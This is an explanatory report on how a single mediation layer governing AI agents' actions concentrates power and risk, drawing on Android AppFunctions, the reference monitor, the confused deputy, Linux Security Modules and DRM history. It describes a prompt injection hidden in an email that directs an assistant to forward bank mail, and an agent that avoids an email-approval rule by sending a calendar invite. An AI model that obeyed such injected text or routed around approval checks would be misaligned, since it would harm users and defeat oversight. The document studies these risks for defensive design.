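# Concentration risks when one mediation layer governs all AI actions on a system

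## What a mediation layer is and how it concentrates power and risk

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software, for example by sending messages, changing files or buying things. The language model at its core cannot do any of this alone. It writes a request, or tool call, that names a function in another program (such as "search emails" or "create event") and supplies the details, and other software then carries the request out. A mediation layer is software that sits between the request and its execution. Every action of every agent on the system must pass through it, and it can allow, change, delay or refuse each one.

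People want such a layer because agents are easy to mislead. Text hidden in a web page or a message can pass for an instruction (prompt injection), so it is safer to keep the check outside the agent. A single layer also applies the same rules to every agent and tool, the advantage that *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) stresses for company networks. It can also catch a series of actions that are harmful only in combination.

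The drawback of a single mediation layer is that it concentrates power and risk. One fault in it can stop every agent on the system, the same rules govern them all, and neither users nor rival companies can avoid the layer's owner.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose a user tells the assistant on her phone to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to Friday. The assistant makes three tool calls: one to search her mail for the supplier's last message, one to look in her calendar for a free hour, and one to send a reply proposing the new time.

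Google's Android already has a path for calls of this kind. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, part of the official documentation, describes how apps can offer functions to assistants such as Google's Gemini, with email search and calendar entries among its examples. As of May 2026 the link to Gemini was in private preview with a group of testers. The assistant does not contact the mail app directly but hands its request to a service inside the operating system. The developer utzcoz (2026), who worked through Android's published source code, lists what that service checks, in order:

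1. whether the calling app is the one it claims to be;
2. whether the employer's policy, on a managed phone, permits app functions;
3. whether the caller holds the general permission and a grant of access to this particular app;
4. whether the function is switched on.

A "no" at any point ends the call. Otherwise, the service connects to the mail app, which runs the search and returns the result, and the service records the call in a log that keeps seven days of history. The calendar lookup and the reply go through the same steps.

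*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, intercepts and evaluates each request before the operating system's kernel executes it, so a refused operation never takes effect. Software that watches events and reacts afterwards cannot block an operation before it takes effect.

The checks on utzcoz's list concern the caller, the target app and the function. None concerns the wording of the reply or the person who will receive it. Now suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's correspondence with her bank. The forwarded mail would come from the same assistant, with the same permission, as the harmless reply. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, examined this gap on Android and split a sound decision about an action *a* into two conditions:

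Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) ∧ TaskAuthorized(*a*)

The data in the action must come from an acceptable source, and the user must have authorised this action, including its recipient. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, a genuine document can go to the wrong person, or an attacker can swap the document without changing the recipient.

Supplying the missing information is difficult. Ahn and Lee built a monitor that recorded which apps the agent had recently read and withheld its messages if any of those apps were untrusted. In the tested runs, it blocked every attack message the agent tried to write, but it also withheld harmless messages written after the agent had read untrusted content. If a monitor like this treated the mail app as untrusted, it would always block the reply needed to move the meeting, because the agent has to read an outsider's email before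 replying.

*Kairos* (2026) concludes that a check that can only release or refuse an action must err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. Other designs therefore allow more outcomes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In the meeting example, the layer could narrow the mail search to the thread with the supplier, or modify the calendar's answer to show the assistant which hours are free but not whom else the user is seeing. It could pause the reply while it rechecks the assistant's authority, defer it until some condition holds, or escalate it to the user for approval. It could roll back the calendar entry, but not a sent email. For this reason, *Kairos* holds an action in a staging area and makes the decision at the moment the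 effect would become irreversible.

All of this depends on the action reaching the check. In a similar case described by Tallam, a rule requires approval before the agent emails an outsider, so the agent adds the outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends an invitation containing the details. Tallam proposes attaching the approval to the capability of sending anything outside, whichever tool does it. Android also has a second route. utzcoz describes ComputerControl, a separate framework in which an agent operates ordinary apps by tapping and typing on a virtual screen. It has its own consent dialog and limits, and shares no code with the function calls. A rule that covered only function calls would not apply to a reply typed into the mail app's window.

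Complete mediation means that no protected action can take effect unchecked. The reference monitor, the classic design for such a check, requires it. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a real deployment needs evidence of where its protected entry points are. If an entry point is missed, even a rule of refusing by default gives no protection there, because, as *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) notes, no decision is ever made about the action.

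### Deciding, enforcing and writing the rules

Tallam distinguishes mediation from enforcement. A layer mediates an action by observing it and evaluating it against the rules, and enforces the rules by intervening, such as by blocking or rewriting the action. When the calendar lookup passes unchanged, the layer has mediated it without enforcing anything. Tallam argues that a layer should be present even where it never intervenes, because a later decision may depend on what the agent read earlier. This is sound security reasoning, but mediating every action also gives the layer's operator a potential record of everything that agents do for the user, most of which no rule forbids.

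Enforcement has two parts, which NIST, the US standards institute, names in its glossaries. The policy decision point decides whether the rules permit a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, a monitor holds an outgoing email, queries a separate policy engine, and blocks the email if the engine rejects it. *Mandato* (2026) keeps the enforcement point minimal and has another service evaluate the rules. The two parts can run on different machines or belong to different companies.

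The rules are set in the policy plane, not in either of these parts. The policy plane consists of the rules and the keys and procedures people use to write and change them. In Android, for example, a configuration setting determines which agents may execute app functions, according to a source code note by a Google engineer, Liao (2025), in *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags*. Another code change, Myren's *Merge "Add app function access internal service" into main*, gives an agent's access to an app three possible states: granted, denied and "unrequestable". An agent missing from the device's allowlist is "unrequestable", so the user can refuse a listed agent but cannot admit an unlisted one. utzcoz found a way around this, an additional list that a person can edit with Android's developer tools, but few phone users will ever use it.

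Six parties have a stake in these rules. Their usual positions are roughly as follows.

| Party | Writing and changing rules | Reading rules | Contesting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Allows or denies a listed agent's access to an app | Settings pages, seldom the full rulebook | Complaint to the platform owner, then a regulator or court |
| Device owner (the user, or an employer) | Can switch whole classes of action off | Own settings and published documentation | As a customer, or as the user does |
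| Platform owner | Writes the checks, the list of agents and the defaults | Everything | Can challenge the state's orders in court |
| Agent maker | Can ask for admission | Published documentation | Platform owner's review, then a regulator or court |
| App maker | Chooses which functions to offer, and can withdraw them | Published documentation | Platform owner's review, then a regulator or court |
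| State | Binds the platform owner by law or order | Whatever it can compel the owner to disclose | Answers challenges in its own courts |

Users have less power in practice than the table suggests, partly because of defaults. According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, an app maker can declare that its app supports user control when an agent calls. If it doesn't, the system grants the caller "always allow" access, and a user who objects has to find the setting and change it. The rules are also hard to check. In August 2026 a test version of Android added a page to list the agents that can act within apps, but Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found it still empty. Employers can disable app functions entirely, using a setting in Android Developers' *Class android.app.admin.DevicePolicyManager*.

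Letting users write the permission rules does not fully solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent. They set most rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them while the agent was working, and they then approved many actions outside their original request.

### Failure, capture and lock-in

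The check can fail by going down or by coming under an attacker's control. A component whose failure stops or endangers everything that depends on it is a single point of failure, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that a shared gateway for agents can become one. If the check goes down when our user wants to move her meeting, the outcome depends on whether the system was designed to fail closed or fail open. A fail-closed system refuses every action, so neither her reply nor anyone else's goes out. A fail-open system allows every action, so the hidden instruction about her bank correspondence goes through too. Compromise is worse than an outage. Tallam calls the compromise of the single deciding component "catastrophic" because an attacker who holds it controls every decision. Designers can reduce the harm from some of these failures. In *Persist AppFunctions agent allowlist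 to disk*, vaibsinghal records that Android's engineers made the phone fall back on the last good copy of its agent list if it cannot parse a new one. This keeps assistants running after a faulty update, though an old copy might still admit an agent that the new list had dropped.

Capture occurs when a company, a government or an insider uses the policy plane for purposes other than those that justified it. This can happen even when the check works perfectly. In the meeting example, the platform owner's assistant sends the reply at once, while a rival's must ask for confirmation three times or does not appear on the list at all. Capture is hard to prove because the same rule often has a respectable reason. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts fraud prevention, privacy and system load as grounds for restricting automated use of a platform, but observes that a blanket ban on agents may also protect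 the platform from a new intermediary on the user's side. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats an agent that stays within the user's instructions and the user's own limits as the user's chosen tool, much like a browser, so it considers blocking the agent equivalent to blocking the user. Platform owners have a clear incentive to favor their own assistants. Android Authority describes Google's ownership of Android as a "unique advantage" in a field where almost every large AI company is building agents, and access for rival assistants has already become a legal dispute.

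Lock-in occurs when a user or developer would lose more by leaving a system than by staying, even though another system is better. Our user dislikes the three confirmations and is thinking of changing phones, but she would lose what her assistant has learned about which meetings she will move. Her calendar app's maker would also have difficulty leaving, because AppFunctions exist only on Android and another system would need its own version. Because she stays, the owner has little reason to improve the rule.

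These risks need separate treatment because a remedy for one can worsen another. The platform owner can keep attackers out of the policy plane by sealing it so that only the platform owner's keys can change a rule, but then nobody else can correct a rule that favours the platform owner. An owner override, which lets the device's owner overrule the installed rules, limits capture, but a fraudster could talk the device's owner into using it. Letting several companies run competing mediation layers on one phone would ease lock-in, but one layer might then handle reading the bank correspondence while another handles sending, and neither could connect the two.

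### What earlier technologies can show

Mediation layers for agents are new, and the Android path was still a preview in 2026. Copy protection, trusted computing (hardware that verifies which software a machine runs), app stores and shared security software have a much longer history. In each, someone other than the user controlled a check that the user's machine could not easily avoid. People have had time to see what the controllers did with that check, what governments asked of them and how far a single fault spread. These technologies resemble agent mediation layers in where the check sits, so their history is most useful for questions that depend on its position.

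The comparison with app stores is weaker where agents change what has to be reviewed. An app store can review a program before anyone installs it. A check on agents has to assess each action when the agent attempts it, often based on a guess about what the user meant, so it needs far more information about the user and will probably make more mistakes. The rules may also be written differently. *Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request and tests each tool call against that policy. This could give the platform owner less control over the rules, although somebody still chooses the model and its instructions.

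The comparison is most open to doubt on lock-in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will eliminate lock-in where customers stayed only because moving their data was tedious, since agents will move it for them. It also predicts that lock-in will survive where a company holds context that nobody can export, or where the other people involved refuse to move. A mediation layer that logs every agent's actions is well placed to gather such context, and an agent can help its user leave only if the layer permits the export.

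## The security case for checking every action in one place, 1972 to 2001

The argument for checking every action in one place dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The alternatives were to use separate machines for separate work or to clear every user for the most secret data on the system, and both were expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force by a panel of specialists, estimated that solving the problem might save the service 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running its classified systems.

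The main obstacle was what the panel called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach other people's data. Locked doors and encrypted lines do not stop such a person. Testing could not prove that a system was secure. Every known team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have shown only that that team had not found a way in.

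### The reference monitor

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list works like a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required any mechanism that does this job to be tamper-proof, to check every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

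Without protection against tampering, an attacker can change the check itself. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, describes how a user who had gained supervisory control could replace parts of the operating system and give his own programs unauthorised access. Exempting some programs from the check is dangerous because they become part of the security apparatus that everyone has to trust, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. The apparatus must be small enough to examine in full, because otherwise nobody can know that it resists tampering or catches every reference. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code had full privileges, and any update from the manufacturer could bring a new flaw.

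Anderson's example of failure on all three counts was the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III could not serve as a reliable check itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely and testers had broken into it more than once.

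A programmer could leave a "trap door" in the software, a hidden way to turn the controls off, and the Air Force could not rule that out in an operating system that its manufacturer wrote and maintained. Anderson therefore wanted the security functions gathered into one or a few modules, which cleared staff would write under controlled conditions. He saw little value in adding a check on top of a weak system. Some Air Force commands had already done this by putting large software packages between their applications and the operating system, and he found the packages costly to run and of little use against a hostile programmer.

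The design did not specify who fills in the grid. Anderson assumed the permissions would come from an external authority, which for the Air Force meant the existing rules on classified information. The organisation that owned the computers also controlled the rules, and it distrusted the supplier. By contrast, when someone uses an AI agent on a phone, the supplier writes both the checks and the list of permitted agents.

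### Two principles for a single check and two against

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the MIT researchers Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for security mechanisms. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they drew the principles from experience and offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

Complete mediation has to hold even during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Most software errors show up in use, but an error that lets the wrong person in usually does not, because ordinary users never try the improper route. Finding it requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little code. Together these two principles favour one small check that everything passes through.

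Under the principle of least common mechanism, by contrast, designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Shared machinery can accidentally carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few. Given the choice, Saltzer and Schroeder would put a new function in a library rather than in the shared core of the system. A user who distrusts a library function can replace it or do without it, but can do neither with a compulsory check.

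Separation of privilege calls for a lock that needs two keys, held by different people or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. A single checkpoint can satisfy the principle by requiring two keys, so sending every action through one place does not require giving one party sole power over the rules there. Least common mechanism is harder to reconcile with a universal check, because the check is itself a mechanism that all users share. A designer can reduce the conflict by keeping the compulsory part small and leaving the rest to components that users can replace.

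Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as a security violation, alongside the unauthorised reading and changing of information, and gave crashing the system as an example. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any access that nobody has expressly permitted. They considered a mistaken refusal safe because somebody would soon notice it, which is reasonable for one user's file but less so for a mechanism that everybody depends on.

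Complete mediation would also have been slow if the system had searched a list of authorised users at every memory reference, so Saltzer and Schroeder described a shortcut in which the system searches the list at the first use and keeps the answer in a fast register. As a result, a user whom the owner removes from the list keeps access through programs already running until the system clears those registers. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves advised scepticism towards remembered answers of this kind.

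### Rules that bind a file's owner

Many systems let the person who creates a file decide who else may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this discretionary control. They contrasted it with nondiscretionary control, now better known as mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that even the file's owner cannot override.

Suppose a company is developing a new product and its manager wants only the people working on it to see the files. Under a mandatory rule, no employee can open a file to people outside the project by changing its permissions. The main worry, though, was programs from outside suppliers rather than disloyal staff. A sorting program, for example, needs access to the data it sorts, and under discretionary control it could use that access to make an illicit copy and share it. Mandatory rules can prevent this with labels. A program with access to both "pricing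 policy" and "new product line" data may write only to files that carry both labels, so it cannot leave a copy where people cleared only for pricing would find it.

This is the early idea that comes closest to what a mediation layer needs for an agent that has just read a stranger's email. The rule holds even if somebody has fooled the program or the user would have approved the action. But it takes the decision away from the user, so the choice of administrator matters a great deal.

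Saltzer and Schroeder examined that position through what they called hierarchical control. A system administrator gives each department's administrator authority over that department's permissions, and so on down. This is useful when, for example, an employee falls ill and a manager has to open a budget file that a colleague needs. But anyone with authority at one level can grant himself access to everything below it, so the system administrator can grant himself access to everything. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that the use and possible abuse of this authority was "completely unchecked". In society at large, by contrast, a policeman normally needs a warrant to search a house, and a creditor needs a court order to take money from a debtor's account.

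Their suggested remedy was the prescript, a condition that applies whenever somebody tries to change the permissions. The system might:

- log the name of the person making the change
- delay the change for a day
- wait until a second person requests the same change
- wait for a signal from a designated party, which they compared to a court order

They conceded that neither existing nor proposed systems had developed the idea very well. But in the same paper that made complete mediation a principle, they also described a scheme for restraining whoever controls the mediator, and they treated that restraint as part of security.

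### The confused deputy

A check can cover every action, resist all tampering and still approve the wrong thing. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. He changed some inessential details.

1. A compiler, the program that translates users' code, was in a system directory named SYSX. The staff wanted it to record usage statistics there, so they gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.
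2. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.
3. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the request, found the compiler's licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

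No check was missing. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The user got it to use the staff's authority for the user's own purpose.

None of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject the SYSX directory by name, because some people had legitimate access to files in it, and rejecting only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Each new clause in the rules for opening a file either created a hole in a secure program or broke a working one. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down,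 they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL could not supply one. The operating system would no longer have to work out whose authority applied to a file name, because the compiler would use a specific capability for each file instead of a name.

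Capabilities also spread the decisions out. Some shared mechanism still has to stop programs from forging tickets, but it need not consult a central list, and whoever holds a ticket can pass it on. The main drawback of that freedom, as Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out, is that an owner who gives somebody a ticket cannot easily take it back, prevent further copies, or find out who has one. Designers can forbid copying, or route each ticket through an intermediate object that the owner can later destroy, but restrictions on copying make capabilities less simple and flexible. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to confine capabilities to the lowest layer of a system, under a conventional list of permissions. Hardy thought such mixed systems sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and wanted capabilities as the foundation of everything. He had an interest in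 the matter, since his employer, Key Logic, had built such a system, but he also reported that its capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with lists, which he had not expected.

AI agents have revived the problem. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies. The assistant that moves a meeting can become one, because it acts with the user's authority on text that a stranger wrote. A ticket that allowed it to write only to the supplier would prevent the theft of the bank correspondence. But if it held one ticket to read all the user's mail and another to write to anyone, a hidden instruction could still influence how the language model combined them.

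### What a monitor can enforce

Hardy's case concerned one kind of mistake, while Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave a general account of what monitoring can and cannot do. It considered any mechanism that observes a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information about the current run so far, but not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

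Write ok(σ) when the policy accepts a run σ, meaning a sequence of steps that may be finite or infinite. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each run separately. A program complies exactly when ok(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
- No later step can redeem a bad beginning. For a finite run τ, ¬ok(τ) implies ¬ok(τσ) for every continuation σ.
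- Every bad run goes wrong at some definite step. If ¬ok(σ), then ¬ok(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which state that a particular bad thing never happens. One example is "Send no message after reading a file", which a monitor with two states can enforce. The monitor starts in a state where sending is allowed, moves to the other when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send.

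A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays receives the service" because it is not a safety property. The seller might still deliver, however long the customer has waited, so no finite record proves a violation. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else after taking the money, but the seller can then do nothing at all. A monitor also cannot enforce control of information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Some policies meet the necessary conditions and still cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing.

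In practice, designers often enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. For example, forbidding all messages after any file has been read prevents messages from leaking file contents, but it also blocks many harmless messages. Ahn and Lee's Android monitor made much the same tradeoff. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class, which is one technical reason to let a mediation layer do more than allow or refuse actions.

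Schneider's result implies that a monitor is much better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. A mediation layer can stop an agent from doing harm, but it cannot in the same way guarantee that an agent or its user will eventually get service. Fair access for a rival's assistant is partly a duty of this kind, so somebody outside the layer has to enforce it.

The other consequence is that the checks need not all be in one place. When several monitors work in tandem, an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it, so together they enforce all their policies. Schneider recommended dividing a policy this way when all the events that matter to one rule occur in one component, because enforcing the rule then means trusting only that component. A central view is most useful for rules about combinations of actions, such as reading in one app and sending from another. Even then, the monitor has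 to recognise every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some may be buried deep in the system.

### Linux separates the hooks from the rules

In 2001 the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, had to choose whether to build one security system into its kernel, the core program that controls the machine. That March the US National Security Agency presented Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a flexible form of mandatory access control, to a meeting of kernel developers. SELinux had several rivals, and each project maintained its own modified kernel, according to *Linux Security Modules* by Smalley, Fraser and Vance.

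Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, accepted the need for better access control but did not want to choose among the competing projects. He favoured a general framework into which anyone could load a security module. *Linux Security Module Framework* attributes this partly to the number of projects and partly to his lack of expertise in sophisticated security policy. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) report in *Linux Security Modules* that he set three conditions. The framework had to be "truly generic", so that changing the security model meant only loading a different module. It had to be simple, efficient and minimally invasive. It also had to support, as an optional module, an existing scheme that splits the administrator's powers into separate privileges. Cowan (2001), in *Linux Security Module Interface*, announced the project that April as a way to ease the tension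 between developers who wanted strong security features and those who wanted a small kernel.

The framework consists mainly of hooks, which are calls that the developers inserted where the kernel is about to use one of its internal objects. When a program asks to create a directory, for example, the kernel first makes its ordinary checks for errors and permissions, then calls a function in the loaded module with the details of the request. The module lets the operation continue or returns an error. The developers placed the hooks this deep because a check at the outer boundary, where programs make their requests, may lack information that the decision needs, and an attacker may be able to change the object between the check and its use.

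This removed the need for everyone to accept one project's rules, and it added little overhead. Wright and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 0.3 percent when compiling the kernel. On a web server, the framework with its network hooks reduced the connection rate by about 5 to 7 percent, and SELinux reduced it by about 16 to 21 percent. People who did not want SELinux could avoid that larger slowdown. The framework supplied the places to check but left the rules to others, so it added no security by itself, as Smalley and colleagues state.

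The separation was also incomplete, because whoever places the hooks limits the rules that anyone can write. Most of the hooks only let a module restrict access. The module could refuse a request that the kernel was about to grant, but the kernel did not usually consult it about requests the kernel had already refused. Wright and colleagues chose this to keep the change small, after deciding that moving all access decisions into modules would be too invasive and would almost certainly introduce security bugs. In *RE* (2003), an angry reply to the project's developers, a critic complained that they had abandoned the "truly generic" design for fear of the kernel programmers, and argued that security has to be designed in from the start. Anderson had already argued for designing security in, but the same kernel programmers would have had to accept a redesign on that scale.

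The Linux Security Modules framework and its modules still depended on the kernel maintainers' consent. When developers proposed another module, Smack, for version 2.6.24 of the kernel, James Morris questioned the framework because only SELinux was using it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security Models for the Kernel* reports that Torvalds declared that the framework would stay. That kept the kernel open to competing policies, but it was one maintainer's decision. The news report *Torvalds On Linux Security Modules* later described developers who were still waiting for their new module to be accepted after three years, and said Torvalds thought there were already too many modules.

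Wright and colleagues knew that no general method could combine arbitrary security policies, so in their original design the first module loaded made the final decision. It determined whether to call any other module and how to combine the results, and it could prevent anyone from unloading it. Owners can choose which module loads first if they can install a different kernel, but the manufacturer chooses on a device that accepts only the manufacturer's kernel.

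## Copy protection and the laws against bypassing it, 1998 to 2017

Record labels, film studios and publishers use digital rights management (DRM) to control what customers do with music, films and books after buying them. A machine's owner is not supposed to be able to replace DRM, whereas someone who runs Linux on her own machine can usually replace a security module she dislikes. Customers who control their own computers can often disable DRM anyway, so in 1998 the US Congress made disabling it unlawful. DRM governs far fewer actions than a mediation layer for AI agents would, but it shows what happens when the law forbids people to disable a check on their own actions.

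### Locked files and key servers

An online store that uses DRM typically works like this:

1. The store encrypts each file, so a copy is useless without the key.
2. The customer opens the file in a licensed player, a program whose maker has agreed to enforce the rights holders' rules and hide the keys from the user.
3. The player identifies the customer's account and computer to a key server and asks for a licence.
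4. The server sends the key along with the rules, such as how many computers may play the file or when the licence expires.

The store can change the rules after the sale by updating the player or attaching new terms to the next licence. In April 2004, for example, a new version of Apple's iTunes let a customer play purchased songs on five computers instead of three, but burn the same playlist to CD only seven times instead of ten.

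DRM is weak because the locked file, the key and the player all end up on a machine that the customer controls. Some later systems keep the keys in special hardware to make them harder to extract, but one person who succeeds can still share an unlocked copy with everybody. For this reason, Halderman and Felten concluded in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that no CD copy protection could keep music off file-sharing networks.

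### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. It also bans making or selling tools designed mainly to bypass controls on access or copying. Someone who unlocks a film she has bought, to watch it on a player the studio has not approved, may break the first ban without infringing any copyright, though courts have disagreed on this. Breaking either ban wilfully and for profit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

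Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the law, including narrow ones for encryption research and making programs work together. It also set up a procedure for temporary exemptions, which the Federal Register (2024) describes as a "fail-safe" for lawful uses such as teaching and criticism. Every three years, people petition the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. They must show that the ban will more likely than not harm lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register takes comments from both sides, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the exemptions.

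An exemption lapses after three years unless somebody asks to renew it. In 2021 the Register of Copyrights supported an exemption that let disabled players use alternative controllers for video games, and urged Congress to make it permanent. Nobody filed a renewal petition for the 2024 round, so she could not recommend keeping it.

The exemptions also cover only the act of bypassing, while the ban on selling bypassing tools stays in force. A farmer may have the right to unlock his tractor for a repair but find no one who can sell him the necessary software without legal risk.

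### The rights holders' case

Recording an album or making a film is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. The US record industry's association reported that music sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009 and blamed piracy, according to *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2014), by the economist Laurina Zhang. Rights holders argue that a lock can be worth having even if experts can break it, because most customers are not experts. That argument depends on keeping easy bypass tools off the market, which is why the law bans the tools as well as the act of bypassing a lock. DRM also makes rentals and subscriptions practical, because it stops a customer who pays a few dollars to watch a film for two days from keeping it.

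The evidence on piracy gives this case some support. Most studies Zhang reviewed found that file sharing displaced some album sales, although several that measured file sharing directly found no significant effect. She also cites a study in which publishers who hired companies to protect their titles from piracy sold more e-books, especially of popular titles. These findings don't settle whether a particular lock prevents enough copying to justify the burden it places on paying customers.

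### Key servers that closed

A customer who already has a key can keep playing her songs without the server, but she needs the server again when she replaces her computer. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of MSN Music, a store it had already closed, that it would stop issuing keys at the end of August. After complaints, it agreed to keep the server running until the end of 2011. Yahoo announced in July that it would turn off its music key servers in September, then offered customers compensation. Walmart announced a shutdown for October but soon reversed the decision. Yahoo and Walmart had advised customers to burn their songs to CDs, which removed the DRM.

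These systems were designed to fail closed because, as Halderman and Felten had pointed out, if DRM software kept working when it could not reach its server, users could escape new restrictions by blocking the connection. They had also warned that such software could lock people out of their own discs if the vendor went bankrupt. The stores that closed in 2008 belonged to large companies that could afford refunds and cared about their reputations. Customers of a bankrupt store would have been less likely to get their money back.

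The researcher Christopher Soghoian asked the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let customers unlock their purchases when a store shut down its servers. A lawyer for the rights holders replied that copyright owners did not owe anybody perpetual access to a work. In 2010 the Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption because she found too little evidence of harm, as the stores had kept their servers on or compensated customers. Customers therefore still relied on companies leaving the business to do this voluntarily.

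### Sony BMG's compact discs

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, sold millions of music CDs that installed copy protection on Windows computers. Halderman and Felten examined both systems, XCP and MediaMax. XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 Sony BMG titles and over 20 million discs.

XCP included a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. It hid every file and program whose name began with a particular five-character prefix, so that users would not find and remove the copy protection. Other software could use the same prefix, and at least two malicious programs did so to hide themselves. MediaMax copied its software to the computer before showing the licence agreement and left it there even if the user declined. It also let any user of the computer replace its program files, so an attacker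 with a limited account could plant code that would run with much greater powers the next time someone inserted a disc.

The repairs created further security holes. The first patch for MediaMax could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent. The web-based uninstallers for both systems left behind a component that let any website download code to the user's computer and run it. Halderman and Felten suspected that the vendors had avoided an ordinary downloadable uninstaller to keep control over who could remove the software.

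The vendors' incentives help explain these choices. Each vendor was a small company with little reputation to lose, and every computer that ran its software made its system more attractive to other labels. Sony BMG had much more to lose but probably knew less about what the software did. A company that buys a mediation layer for its agents from an outside vendor could be in a similar position.

The legal ban also delayed disclosure of the problem. John Guarino, a New York computer technician, found the hidden files and sent his logs to the security company F-Secure. F-Secure contacted Sony on 17 October, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), or on 4 October, according to SC Magazine, citing Business Week. The public learned of the rootkit only on 31 October, when the Windows expert Mark Russinovich described it on his blog. Halderman and Felten later told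 the Copyright Office that they had known of problems with XCP almost a month before the news broke but delayed publishing while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Sony BMG pulled the XCP discs from shops in mid-November.

In *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, Perzanowski and Mulligan (2007) called on Congress to create permanent exemptions for security research and for distributing tools that remove harmful copy protection. By then, the Copyright Office had granted a temporary exemption limited to CDs with security flaws. A broader exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015 (HackerOne, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*).

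### Rules that served other ends

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the price. The company that had sold the books through Amazon's store did not hold the US rights. A student who had been reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for school sued, saying the deletion had made his notes useless. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, apologised and called the decision "stupid". In the settlement Amazon promised not to delete books from US customers' Kindles except in listed circumstances, such as a refund request, a court order or malicious code.

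This is only a mild case of capture, because Amazon was responding to a real copyright problem. But a bookshop that sells an unauthorised edition cannot take the copies back from its customers' homes, and most Kindle owners had not known that Amazon could do the equivalent. Amazon's promise limited how it would use that power but left the power in place, and the exception for court orders meant that a government could still use it.

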